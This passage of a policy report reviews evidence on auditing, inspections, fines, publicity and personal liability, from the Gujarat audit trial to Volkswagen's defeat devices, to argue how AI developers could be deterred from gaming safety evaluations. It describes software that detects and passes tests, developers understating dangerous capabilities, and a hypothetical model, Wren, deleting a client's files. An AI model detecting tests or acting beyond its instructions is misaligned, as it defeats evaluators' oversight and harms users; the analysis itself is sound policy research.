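Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half in the new system for two years, 2009 and 2010. It made four changes:

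- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the 20 per cent figure but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

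Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at plants under the old system. This let Duflo and colleagues compare reported and actual pollution in both groups at about the same time.

| Share of readings | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulates just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulates just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
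| All pollutants: actually within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| All pollutants: falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the particulate limit, but back-checks found 59 per cent above it. The false readings clustered just under the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, where they showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but some auditors still reported implausibly many readings in that range.

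These figures give a rough estimate of detection power, *d*. Under the old system, 44 per cent of readings were actually above the limit, and auditors hid about two thirds of those, so *d* was about 0.35. Under the new system, they hid about one in seven, so *d* rose to about 0.86. If audits of Larkfield improved by as much and the regulator audited every model, the fine needed to outweigh a $200 million gain would fall from about $570 million to about $230 million.

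In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both the old and new systems, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the effect was not simply due to better auditors joining it. This is the trial's most useful result for AI, because it suggests that an evaluator's honesty depends heavily on who chooses it, who pays it and who checks its work.

The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. For one common measure of water pollution, a fifth of a standard deviation is more than the legal limit. The reduction came mostly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and the estimate fell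 to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings.

Nearly all of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in under 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit. Honest audits made every violation more visible, but raised the expected penalty much more for plants the regulator was willing to punish severely.

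### Which change made the difference

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and some parts would probably not work alone. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still get work. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings as before.

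There is some evidence on the effect of the accuracy payments, because they began a year later than the rest. Reported pollution in the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the payments started. Every auditor in the new system became eligible at the same time, so something else could have caused the jump, but the timing suggests that the payments mattered.

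The evidence on back-checks is weaker. In the final round, audit firms with a recently back-checked reading became more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected checks. Perhaps they realised that someone might check them there too. If so, back-checks can improve an auditor's work beyond the cases in the sample.

The Gujarat scheme paid auditors for accuracy, whether the reading was good or bad, rather than offering a bounty for each violation found. An auditor at a clean plant could therefore earn the full fee by truthfully reporting that it was clean.

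Duflo and colleagues estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but they consider both figures very tentative. They also warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. The state regulator still found the results convincing enough to act on. In January 2015 it issued new guidelines with random assignment, fees that auditors and plants could not negotiate, and random checks, according to the IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*.

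### More inspections, but at random

The same researchers tested whether more frequent government inspections would help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), they doubled the inspection rate for a group of Gujarati plants and had the regulator assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves. When the regulator decided where to go, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and might visit the dirtiest plants ten times a year. Using a model of these choices, they estimated by simulation that the regulator's chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. The trial did not compare the two kinds of visit directly. They also found that the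 regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, so better monitoring would have helped it further.

This complicates the case for committing to random audits. Doubling *a* does not double deterrence if the extra audits mostly go to companies that were already complying, or to violators the regulator would not punish. Discretion helps only if the regulator has some idea which companies to audit and isn't protecting any of them.

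California's workplace safety regulator inspected some firms chosen at random within dangerous industries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of injury claims by 26 per cent, and that the improvement lasted at least five years. The study found no sign of lost jobs or sales.

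The study is not quite a randomised trial, and a US Department of Labor review rates its evidence as moderate. Levine and colleagues did not know the full list of firms the regulator had drawn from, so they had to build a comparison group by matching on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited.

A later study of the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), had similar results. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) examined a programme that allocated some inspections at random and found that each inspection led to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries over five years. The programme covered workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health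 and safety inspections*. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing its targets better. Random selection seems to work reasonably well within a group already known to be risky, and the developers of the most advanced AI models are such a group.

Both American studies measure what happens to a firm after an inspector visits. They do not show how firms respond to the threat of a visit, which matters most for deterring gaming. An inspection can also improve safety without deterring anyone, because the inspector may point out a hazard the owner hadn't noticed.

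Levine and colleagues measured injuries from insurance claims because inspections can change how carefully a company keeps its own safety logs. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. An AI regulator that punished selective reporting might see a similar rise in bad test results, even if the models had not become more dangerous.

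### What carries over to AI evaluators

The conflict of interest in AI is much the same as it was in Gujarat, so the trial strongly supports having someone other than the developer choose and pay the evaluator, and having someone else repeat part of the evaluator's work. It gives little support for making only one of these changes.

Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy in AI because there are few developers. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, so an auditor that displeased one plant could find work elsewhere. If only a few developers lead the field and only a few evaluators can test their models, random assignment will repeatedly pair the same developers and evaluators, and a developer could win favor with all of the evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive,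 as it probably is for an AI company. They expect reputation to matter more in a concentrated market, but point out that in the United States it has not kept reports reliable without oversight.

There are so few AI developers that if a trial placed half of them in a new audit system, researchers could not distinguish the system's effect from chance. Researchers could instead randomise which models or safety claims receive a second check. A regulator might also be able to audit every major release. The difficult choice would then be what to examine in each audit.

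AI products change much faster than factories. In Gujarat, a back-check measured the same chimney ten days after the original audit, but a developer can alter a model or its filters overnight. However, a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second evaluator to test, whereas an auditor cannot measure a factory's past emissions again. The second evaluator would still need to confirm that the copy matches the product on sale.

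The biggest difference is that AI evaluation results are harder to compare. The auditors and the colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence of a false report. With an AI model, two honest evaluators can get very different results if one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. If one evaluator gets Wren to solve 5 hacking tasks and a second gets it to solve 60, the first clearly understated the danger, but it may have been dishonest, careless or just less skilled.

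Paying evaluators for agreement with a back-check could make matters worse, because if the second evaluator uses weak methods, the first earns most by using equally weak ones. For tests of dangerous abilities, penalising an evaluator only when the back-check finds an ability that the evaluator missed would be safer. An evaluator that finds more than the back-check did, and can demonstrate it, should not be penalised.

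## Statistical studies of inspections, fines and publicity

Researchers can sometimes persuade a regulator to assign inspections at random, but they can hardly ever randomize fines, scandals or prison sentences. To study those, economists look for quirks of timing, geography or administrative rules that expose similar firms to different risks.

### A fine on one mill changes conduct at others

*Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large American pulp and paper mills, which had to report their own water pollution every month. The records, from 1988 to 1996, contain 2,132 inspections and 423 violations but only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. The study compared how often mills broke their pollution limits in the year after the regulator fined any mill in the state with how often they did so at other times. It also allowed for lasting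 differences between mills and for regulators' tendency to inspect mills they suspected.

One additional fine reduced violations by mills across the state by about two thirds in the following year. The other mills responded almost as strongly as the one fined. The effect across the state fell to about 27 per cent in the second year. Warnings and formal orders had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection had a much smaller effect than an extra fine. The raw violation rate was also 62 per cent lower in years after a fine, so the result doesn't depend on elaborate statistics.

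Such small fines probably worked because regulators punished few of the violations they knew about, so a fine on a neighbour was new information. The amount seems to have mattered less, since a fine 10 per cent larger reduced violations by only about 1 per cent more.

A fine on one company raises other companies' estimates of *p* in the basic condition for deterrence, *p* × *F* > *g*. Suppose Larkfield raises its estimate from 0.05 to 0.15 after the regulator fines a rival. If the fine for gaming is $1 billion, the expected penalty rises from $50 million to $150 million. That deters Larkfield from gaming an evaluation if it would gain $100 million, but not if it would gain $200 million.

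Twenty-four fines from eight regulators are a small basis for such a large estimate, and a state that starts fining mills may also be getting tougher in other ways. Mills might also have responded to the fines by hiding violations. Shimshack and Ward checked for this and found that mills reported much the same compliance whether or not an inspector was present. They point out that employees can go to jail for falsifying these reports, whereas the company pays the fines for pollution. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own test results could not assume the same honesty without a similar penalty for lying.

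Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed the wider literature in *The Effectiveness of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement* and concluded that inspections and penalties reduce violations both at the plants they target and at others. They also found significant reductions in emissions, so plants did more than correct their paperwork. But much of this research covers American plants that regulators already inspected regularly, so it is weak evidence about an industry that nobody has inspected before. Shimshack (2014) still called the subject "understudied and controversial" in *The Economics of Environmental Monitoring and Enforcement*.

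### Penalties that rise for repeat offenders

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classes the worst air polluters as "high priority violators" and gives them more inspections and larger fines until they fix the problem. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated that without this escalation, pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher for the same total fines, or the EPA would need fines 519 per cent higher to keep the damage the same.

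Escalating fines reduce the amount plants pay because the threat of a large fine provides most of the deterrence. Suppose a plant has had one leak and expects nine more unless it spends $480,000 on new equipment. It will invest if each later leak would cost it more than about $53,000. A flat fine would have to be that high for the first leak too, while an escalating fine could start at $5,000 and give the plant just as much reason to invest.

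The data cover nearly every plant in the high-polluting industries, with more than 2.3 million quarterly records from 2007 to 2013. Blundell and colleagues used differences in enforcement between regions and industries to estimate how much plants would pay to avoid fines, inspections and high-priority status. In the working-paper version, three months in that status cost a plant as much as a $10,900 fine. When they simulated other rules, making fines escalate even faster had little effect on pollution.

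These results come from simulations, so their reliability depends on whether plants look ahead and understand how the EPA will treat them. Escalation also suits offences that are minor, frequent and partly accidental. If Larkfield can earn $200 million from gaming a single evaluation, a low penalty for a first offence gives it an incentive to commit one. Escalation seems more useful for weak testing and incomplete reporting, where honest developers also make mistakes and a regulator mainly wants them to improve.

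### Known schedules and known procedures

Under American air-quality law, many monitors measure fine particles on only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 monitoring sites on measured and unmeasured days. Almost nothing else follows a six-day cycle, so a difference between the two kinds of day is good evidence that somebody was responding to the schedule.

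| Monitoring | Extra pollution on unmeasured days |
|---|---|
| One day in six | 1.6% |
| One day in six, after a month above the annual limit | over 7% |
| One day in three | under 0.3%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Every day | none found |
| One day in six, after the monitor's removal | none found |

The average gap between measured and unmeasured days was small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it was much larger when a county was at risk of failing the standard. Air quality seems to have improved on measured days without getting worse on the others. Local governments may have helped to arrange this, as they were 10 per cent more likely to issue a public warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a day when the monitors were running.

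The satellite passes once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures the whole column of air above an area ten kilometres across. It can't show which factories cut back or whether anyone planned it. Still, the study supports keeping audit dates secret and suggests a developer close to a threshold will try hardest to game the test. More frequent checks also reduced gaming, although Zou found some signs of it at sites that were monitored every third day and were far from any daily monitor.

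European carmakers knew the fuel test procedure in detail. They paid specialist firms to run each car through a fixed series of speeds in a laboratory. The rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars, so carmakers removed wing mirrors, taped over seams and over-inflated the tyres. The test became much more important after 2007, when the European Union announced carbon limits based on its results and member states began linking car taxes to them.

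Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared official fuel-consumption ratings with fuel-card records from about 266,000 Dutch drivers. Real fuel use was about 12 per cent above the official figure for cars released in 1998 and almost 55 per cent above it for those released in 2014. A 2014 car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres therefore used about 6.2. They calculate that around 65 per cent of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false. The gap between real and official fuel use grew substantially for all the large carmakers.

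It is hard to prove that the regulation caused the gaming, because no carmaker was exempt and could serve as a comparison. But the timing fits, and the increase remained after controlling for the model, the driver's mileage and the month of driving. The drivers mostly drove company cars and did not pay for their fuel, which might have made them careless. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, checked the pattern with eleven sources covering almost 600,000 cars in six countries. In ICCT's *Real-World Fuel Consumption of Popular European Passenger Car Models* (2015), the gap grew from 8 to 40 per cent overall and reached 36 per cent even for private cars.

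In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, a strict standard roughly tripled what one carmaker could gain by gaming while its rivals stayed honest. A safety threshold for AI could likewise increase *g*, the gain from gaming, when it becomes binding. They also found that buyers benefited on balance, even when the ratings fooled them, because gaming was cheaper than real improvements and carmakers passed on some of the savings. Much of the harm fell on the wider public through air pollution and climate change. A regulator therefore can't count on customers to object to a gamed test.

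One remedy is to measure the product in use. ICCT (2019) recommended official monitoring of real fuel consumption, using the meters that a new regulation required in new cars. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to sample a model's responses to ordinary users and compare them with its test results.

Pollution monitors improved enforcement in China, but cities can win over the companies that operate them. *Informed Enforcement* compared areas that received real-time air monitors, under criteria set by the central government, with areas that did not. Officials near the monitors took more action against local firms and chose their targets better, and pollution fell. In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 study, operators were assigned to cities in a way unrelated to the cities' earlier pollution or economy. Some cities then signed other contracts with their assigned operators, and air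 pollution dropped around the time of signing. If a regulator assigned evaluators to AI developers at random, as Gujarat's regulator did with auditors, it would also need to stop developers from buying other services from those evaluators.

### Publicity as a penalty

In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cut-off. The cut-off was $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in the rest. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened near workplaces penalised just above the cut-off with what happened near those penalised just below it. The two groups should otherwise be similar, because a workplace penalised $41,000 is probably not much more dangerous than one penalised $39,000.

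After OSHA issued a press release about a workplace, inspectors found 73 per cent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release, but that number is much less certain than the 73 per cent. An earlier draft of the paper put it at 40 or more, and in Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020) Johnson acknowledges that it rests on "some assumptions", including how many nearby workplaces OSHA goes on to inspect.

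The main doubt about the study is that OSHA records violations only where it inspects. If a press release changed which workplaces OSHA inspected, for example by prompting workers to complain, the workplaces in the records would no longer be comparable. Johnson's 2017 draft provides some reassurance by showing that inspections triggered by a death or other serious accident also became less common after a press release.

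The improvement appeared only in areas with strong unions. Johnson attributes this to workers using the news to demand safer conditions, and employers acting early to avoid such demands. AI developers have few unionised staff, but they depend on researchers who can easily find another job, so publicity about a gamed evaluation might work in a similar way. Publicity would have less effect if those researchers cared more about launching first, or held shares that would lose value in a scandal.

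Publicity costs a regulator little money, but it can do lasting harm if the accusation is wrong. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an article arguing that OSHA's press releases embellished inspectors' allegations and used harsh words that the official citations did not. An AI regulator could refund a fine after a successful appeal more easily than it could restore the reputation of a developer it wrongly accused.

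### Deceived customers and harmed strangers

When news of misconduct breaks, the fall in a company's market value usually differs from the fine it will have to pay. Economists subtract the expected legal costs from this fall and call the remainder the reputational loss. It is roughly what investors think the company will lose because customers, lenders and staff trust it less. If Larkfield's market value falls by $900 million and investors expect $300 million in fines and damages, its reputational loss is $600 million.

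Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, applied this method to 478 violations by listed American companies between 1980 and 2000. Share prices fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain. Polluters therefore suffered little or no reputational loss, and nearly all of the deterrence had to come from the law.

The findings for false accounts are very different. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) studied 585 companies that faced enforcement for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million, but the reputational loss was more than 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties combined. That loss excludes the part of the fall in share price that merely corrected earlier inflation.

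In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) examined share prices after British authorities announced penalties against financial firms. Firms that had wronged their customers or investors suffered reputational losses of nearly nine times the fine, while those that had harmed third parties suffered no such loss.

The reason is that people who deal with a company can punish it by changing the terms on which they do so. A deceived customer can leave or insist on a lower price, and a deceived investor can demand a higher return. Someone who lives downstream of a polluting paper mill probably buys little of its paper, so has little business to withdraw. Customers also learn little from misconduct towards strangers about how the company will treat them. Still, companies that harm strangers can lose business, as BP did when its fuel sales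 and margins fell after its 2010 oil spill, which Johnson's draft mentions. Volkswagen also lost heavily, but it had deceived its buyers as well as harming strangers with its diesel exhaust.

In all these estimates, the reputational loss is whatever is left after subtracting other costs, so any error in the expected fine changes it too. They also cover only listed companies whose misconduct became public.

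An unsafe AI model can harm customers or outsiders, depending on what the developer concealed. Suppose Larkfield games a test of whether Wren stays within its instructions, and Wren then deletes a client's files. The victim is a customer, and other clients will worry about their own files. If Larkfield instead games a test of whether Wren can help build a biological weapon, the likely victims are people who have never used it. Some customers might even prefer a model with weaker safeguards, because it refuses fewer of their requests.

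A reputational loss, *L*, adds to the penalty, so gaming does not pay when

*p* × (*F* + *L*) > *g*.

With *p* = 0.2 and a gain of $200 million, the fine *F* and the market loss *L* must together exceed $1 billion. If customers' reactions would cost Larkfield $700 million, a fine of just over $300 million is enough. If customers wouldn't react, the fine alone must exceed $1 billion. Legal penalties therefore probably need to be largest for gaming tests of the most dangerous abilities, because market losses will be smallest there. Insurers and business clients could raise those losses by treating any gamed test as a sign that the developer's other claims are false too.

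### The share of fraud that stays hidden

Official records can't supply a value for *p* because they omit undiscovered offences. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates it using the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who, along with investors and journalists, examined these companies with unusual suspicion.

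Suppose, for illustration, that fraud from before the collapse came to light at 9 per cent of Andersen's former clients and at 3 per cent of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, it was only a third as likely to come to light at the other companies. Some fraud at Andersen's former clients will have stayed hidden despite the intense scrutiny, so at most a third of fraud came to light under normal scrutiny.

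Dyck and colleagues' actual estimate is also about one third. They calculate that in an average year 10 per cent of large listed American companies are committing securities fraud, with an error range of 7 to 14 per cent.

The method fails if Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with, an obvious worry because Andersen audited Enron. Dyck and colleagues argue from earlier comparisons that the clients were not. On the other hand, investors became more suspicious of every large company after Enron, which would have exposed more fraud in the comparison group and made normal detection look better than it was.

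If *p* is one third, a penalty would have to be more than three times the gain, or over $600 million in Larkfield's case. A *p* of one third is probably too high for AI. Listed companies publish audited accounts every year, thousands of investors look for errors in them, and companies that report false profits eventually run out of cash. A gamed safety evaluation may never produce any visible sign, and the developer may have withdrawn the model before anyone checks.

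### Penalties on individuals

There is much less evidence on whether personal liability changes conduct. In the 2011 financial year, US courts sentenced managers to a combined 89 years in prison for environmental crimes, according to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement*. But such sentences usually come with company fines and new inspections, so researchers can rarely separate the effects of each.

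The best-known reform is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires chief executives and finance chiefs of listed American companies to certify their accounts personally. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) compared companies' accounts before and after the Act. Before it, managers increasingly used accounting judgements to make profits look better. They did this less after 2002, but made more use of business decisions for the same purpose, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, which are legal and hard to challenge.

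The Act also created a new audit regulator and stricter internal controls, and it followed scandals that had already frightened executives. It applied to all listed companies at about the same time, so the study can't isolate the effect of the signature. The shift in methods is still a warning for AI. If Larkfield's head of testing had to certify every result, she might stop reporting selectively and instead give Wren too little time on the hacking test, which is much harder to treat as a crime.

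Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, looked at the signatures alone. In the summer of 2002 American regulators ordered the heads of several hundred large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent accounts. The study found no significant reaction in share prices, whether or not a company's executives signed on time. Investors may already have known which accounts to trust. Share prices also can't show whether executives checked their figures more carefully before signing.

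The most convincing evidence is probably from nineteenth-century banking. New England bank managers could lose personal wealth if their bank failed, including, at first, property their wives had brought to the marriage. New laws then protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers in the same state could therefore have very different amounts at risk, depending on when they married.

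*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compared banks run by the two kinds of manager between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had the new protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and were more likely to keep bad loans alive. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest among managers with wealthy wives, as expected if having less money at risk caused it. However, bankers who married later may have differed in other ways. The bankers in this study also stood to lose money when their bank did badly, whether or not they had lied.

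The evidence on more recent banking reforms is weaker. Since 2016 Britain has made named senior bankers answerable for specific parts of their business. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) drew largely on surveys and interviews. Most firms reported better behaviour, but managers have good reason to tell their regulator that its rules are working.

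Researchers know more about what happens to managers after misconduct is exposed. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) traced 2,206 people whom American authorities held responsible for false financial accounts. By the end of the proceedings, 93 per cent had lost their jobs and 28 per cent faced criminal charges.

Those consequences were severe, but they fell only on people whom the authorities identified. If a third of frauds come to light and all of those lead to proceedings, which is a generous assumption, a guilty manager has about a 31 per cent chance of losing her job. Larkfield's head of testing had $3 million at stake, so her expected loss was about $930,000, less than half of her $2 million bonus.

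## Emissions-test cheating cases since the 1990s

The statistical studies suggest that a fine on one company makes its neighbours more careful for a year or two. Cases of emissions cheating provide a rougher check on deterrence over a longer period, because American authorities have repeatedly punished car and engine makers for it since 1995. They pursued the engine maker Cummins twice.

### The truck engines of 1998

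In October 1998, seven makers of heavy diesel engines, which together held 95 per cent of the US market, settled charges that they had put defeat devices in about 1.3 million engines. The 20-minute official test simulated stop-and-go city driving. According to Heavy Duty Trucking (1998), the software switched to a fuel-saving mode at highway speeds, and some of these engines had been on sale since 1988. On the highway they emitted up to three times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA ANNOUNCE ONE BILLION DOLLAR SETTLEMENT WITH DIESEL ENGINE INDUSTRY* (1998). The EPA found the problem in 1997 when it tested one maker's engine.

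Fuel is a large cost for trucking firms, and an engine that kept its emission controls running on the highway would have burned more fuel than rival engines. That may be why nearly the whole industry cheated in the same way. In Guo, Parlane and Ryan's model of two carmakers, competition similarly leads both to cheat.

The settlement cost the makers more than $1 billion, but the civil penalty was only $83.4 million, or about $64 an engine. They also agreed to spend $109.5 million on projects to reduce NOx. The rest, more than $850 million, was for cleaner new engines, cleaner rebuilds of old ones, recalls and extra testing. They would have had to spend much of that anyway if they had complied from the start. The penalty and the NOx projects, which clearly went beyond compliance, come to about $193 million, or $148 an engine.

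Janet Reno, then Attorney General, said the settlement showed that "an ounce of compliance is worth a pound of penalties". The figures don't really support that. An engine that saves fuel on every highway trip is probably worth much more than $148 to its buyer, and some makers had been selling such engines for nine years.

The Clean Air Act bans any device designed to defeat an engine's emission controls, whether or not the engine passes the test. Jalopnik's *How The EPA Won $1 Billion From Diesel Cheaters Long Before VW* defends the engine makers, arguing that the EPA in effect sued them for failing a highway test that it had never written. The argument has some merit, since the agency had chosen a test that ignored highway driving, but the makers could have known about the ban from the Act itself.

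The 1998 penalty was a record, but earlier ones were small as well. General Motors had settled for $45 million in 1995 over defeat devices in 500,000 Cadillacs, or $90 a car. Ford settled for $7.8 million and Honda for $267 million in June 1998. None of these announcements mentioned punishing any individual.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter American NOx standards. The company wanted to sell the cars as "clean diesel", and its management considered the project an important strategic goal. When the engineers concluded that they could not make an engine that both met the standards and attracted enough customers, they decided to use software to cheat the test, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

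Regulators tested each type of car by running it through a published series of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. Volkswagen's software detected that series and kept the emission controls fully on until the test ended. The software cut the controls back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides (NOx). Volkswagen installed it in about 590,000 cars sold in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016.

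According to prosecutors, some staff objected to the project at a meeting led by the head of engine development, who then authorised it. Around 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail in some cars, and engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much stress on those parts. The engineers explained the defeat device to two senior managers, who, prosecutors say, encouraged them to keep hiding it.

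In 2014 the engineers improved the device so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. The software also began checking the angle of the steering wheel, which made detection more reliable. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road through a software update, and told regulators and customers that the update would improve durability and emissions. Malik's model of avoidance assumes that offenders pay for concealment once, in advance, but Volkswagen kept paying for it for as long as the cars were on sale.

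The official test had almost no chance of detecting this device, which was designed to pass it. Outsiders exposed the device by comparing emissions on the road with emissions on the dynamometer. The ICCT commissioned West Virginia University to make the comparison, and the university published large discrepancies in March 2014.

Establishing the cause took another 18 months. California's air regulator, working with the EPA, tested cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Employees answered with test results and presentations meant to suggest innocent mechanical faults, and the company later pleaded guilty to obstructing justice by destroying documents. The road tests showed that something was wrong, but a gap between official test results and road emissions has many possible explanations, and the people who knew the true one had strong reasons to offer the others.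 An AI developer could respond similarly to a gap between its scores on public and held-out tests.

### The cost in the United States

The Justice Department's announcement lists what Volkswagen agreed to pay, in five parts.

| Part | Agreed | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0-litre cars: buybacks, repairs and environmental harm | June 2016 | $14.7 billion |
| 3.0-litre cars: the same | December 2016 | $1 billion |
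| Criminal fine | January 2017 | $2.8 billion |
| Civil penalty for pollution and false customs declarations | January 2017 | $1.45 billion |
| Civil penalty for related financial claims | January 2017 | $50 million |

Volkswagen's total is $20 billion, or about $34,000 a car, which is probably more than most of the cars cost new. The fines and civil penalties alone come to about $7,300 a car, more than a hundred times the 1998 civil penalty per engine. Most of the money was various kinds of compensation, but that makes little difference to deterrence, since a company loses the same amount whether it pays the Treasury or a customer. Volkswagen could, however, recover some of the money by repairing and reselling cars it bought back.

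None of this includes German fines, which exceeded €1 billion, or the loss of reputation that shareholders suffered.

### Penalties for individuals

US prosecutors charged six Volkswagen executives and employees in January 2017. Only one, Oliver Schmidt, was in custody, after agents arrested him in Miami during a visit. The other five were believed to be in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Schmidt and James Liang, an engineer charged earlier, pleaded guilty and went to prison.

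German courts were much slower. In May 2025, almost ten years after the scandal broke, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reports that the cheating caused €2.1 billion of damage to drivers. A separate Munich trial concerning Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi ended in 2023, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since upheld the verdicts, according to Particle.news' *Germany’s Top Court Upholds Conviction of Ex-Audi Chief Stadler in Diesel Scandal*.

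| Person | Position | Sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer | 3 years 4 months in prison (US, 2017) | Final |
| Oliver Schmidt | Head of the US environment and engineering office | 7 years in prison (US, 2017) | Final |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development | 4 years 6 months in prison (Germany, 2025) | Under appeal |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | 2 years 7 months in prison (Germany, 2025) | Under appeal |
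| Not named here | Department head | 1 year 10 months, suspended (Germany, 2025) | Under appeal |
| Not named here | Development chief of the Volkswagen brand | 1 year 3 months, suspended (Germany, 2025) | Under appeal |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | 1 year 9 months, suspended, and €1.1 million (Germany, 2023) | Final |
| Wolfgang Hatz | Head of engines at Audi | 2 years, suspended, and €400,000 (Germany, 2023) | Final |
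| Not named here | Engineer at Audi | 1 year 9 months, suspended, and €50,000 (Germany, 2023) | Final |

The most senior of the four defendants sentenced in Braunschweig received the lightest sentence. The four see themselves as scapegoats, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*, and it is not yet clear when their appeals will be decided.

Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until 2015, went on trial in September 2024 and denied any criminal responsibility. The court interrupted the trial after a few days because he had an accident, and has since provisionally discontinued the case because he is unfit to stand trial. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* reported in November 2026 that it was still open whether the case would ever resume.

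The fifth and last large Volkswagen diesel trial in Braunschweig opened on 24 November 2026, with six defendants. Four trials are now running there, and the newest has hearings scheduled until December 2028, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. The fourth trial began with eleven defendants, but prosecutors dropped the cases against eight of them in return for payments. A former head of Volkswagen's American business was reportedly one of the eight and paid €48,500. Prosecutors have also opened 34 cases over suspected false testimony in the earlier proceedings.

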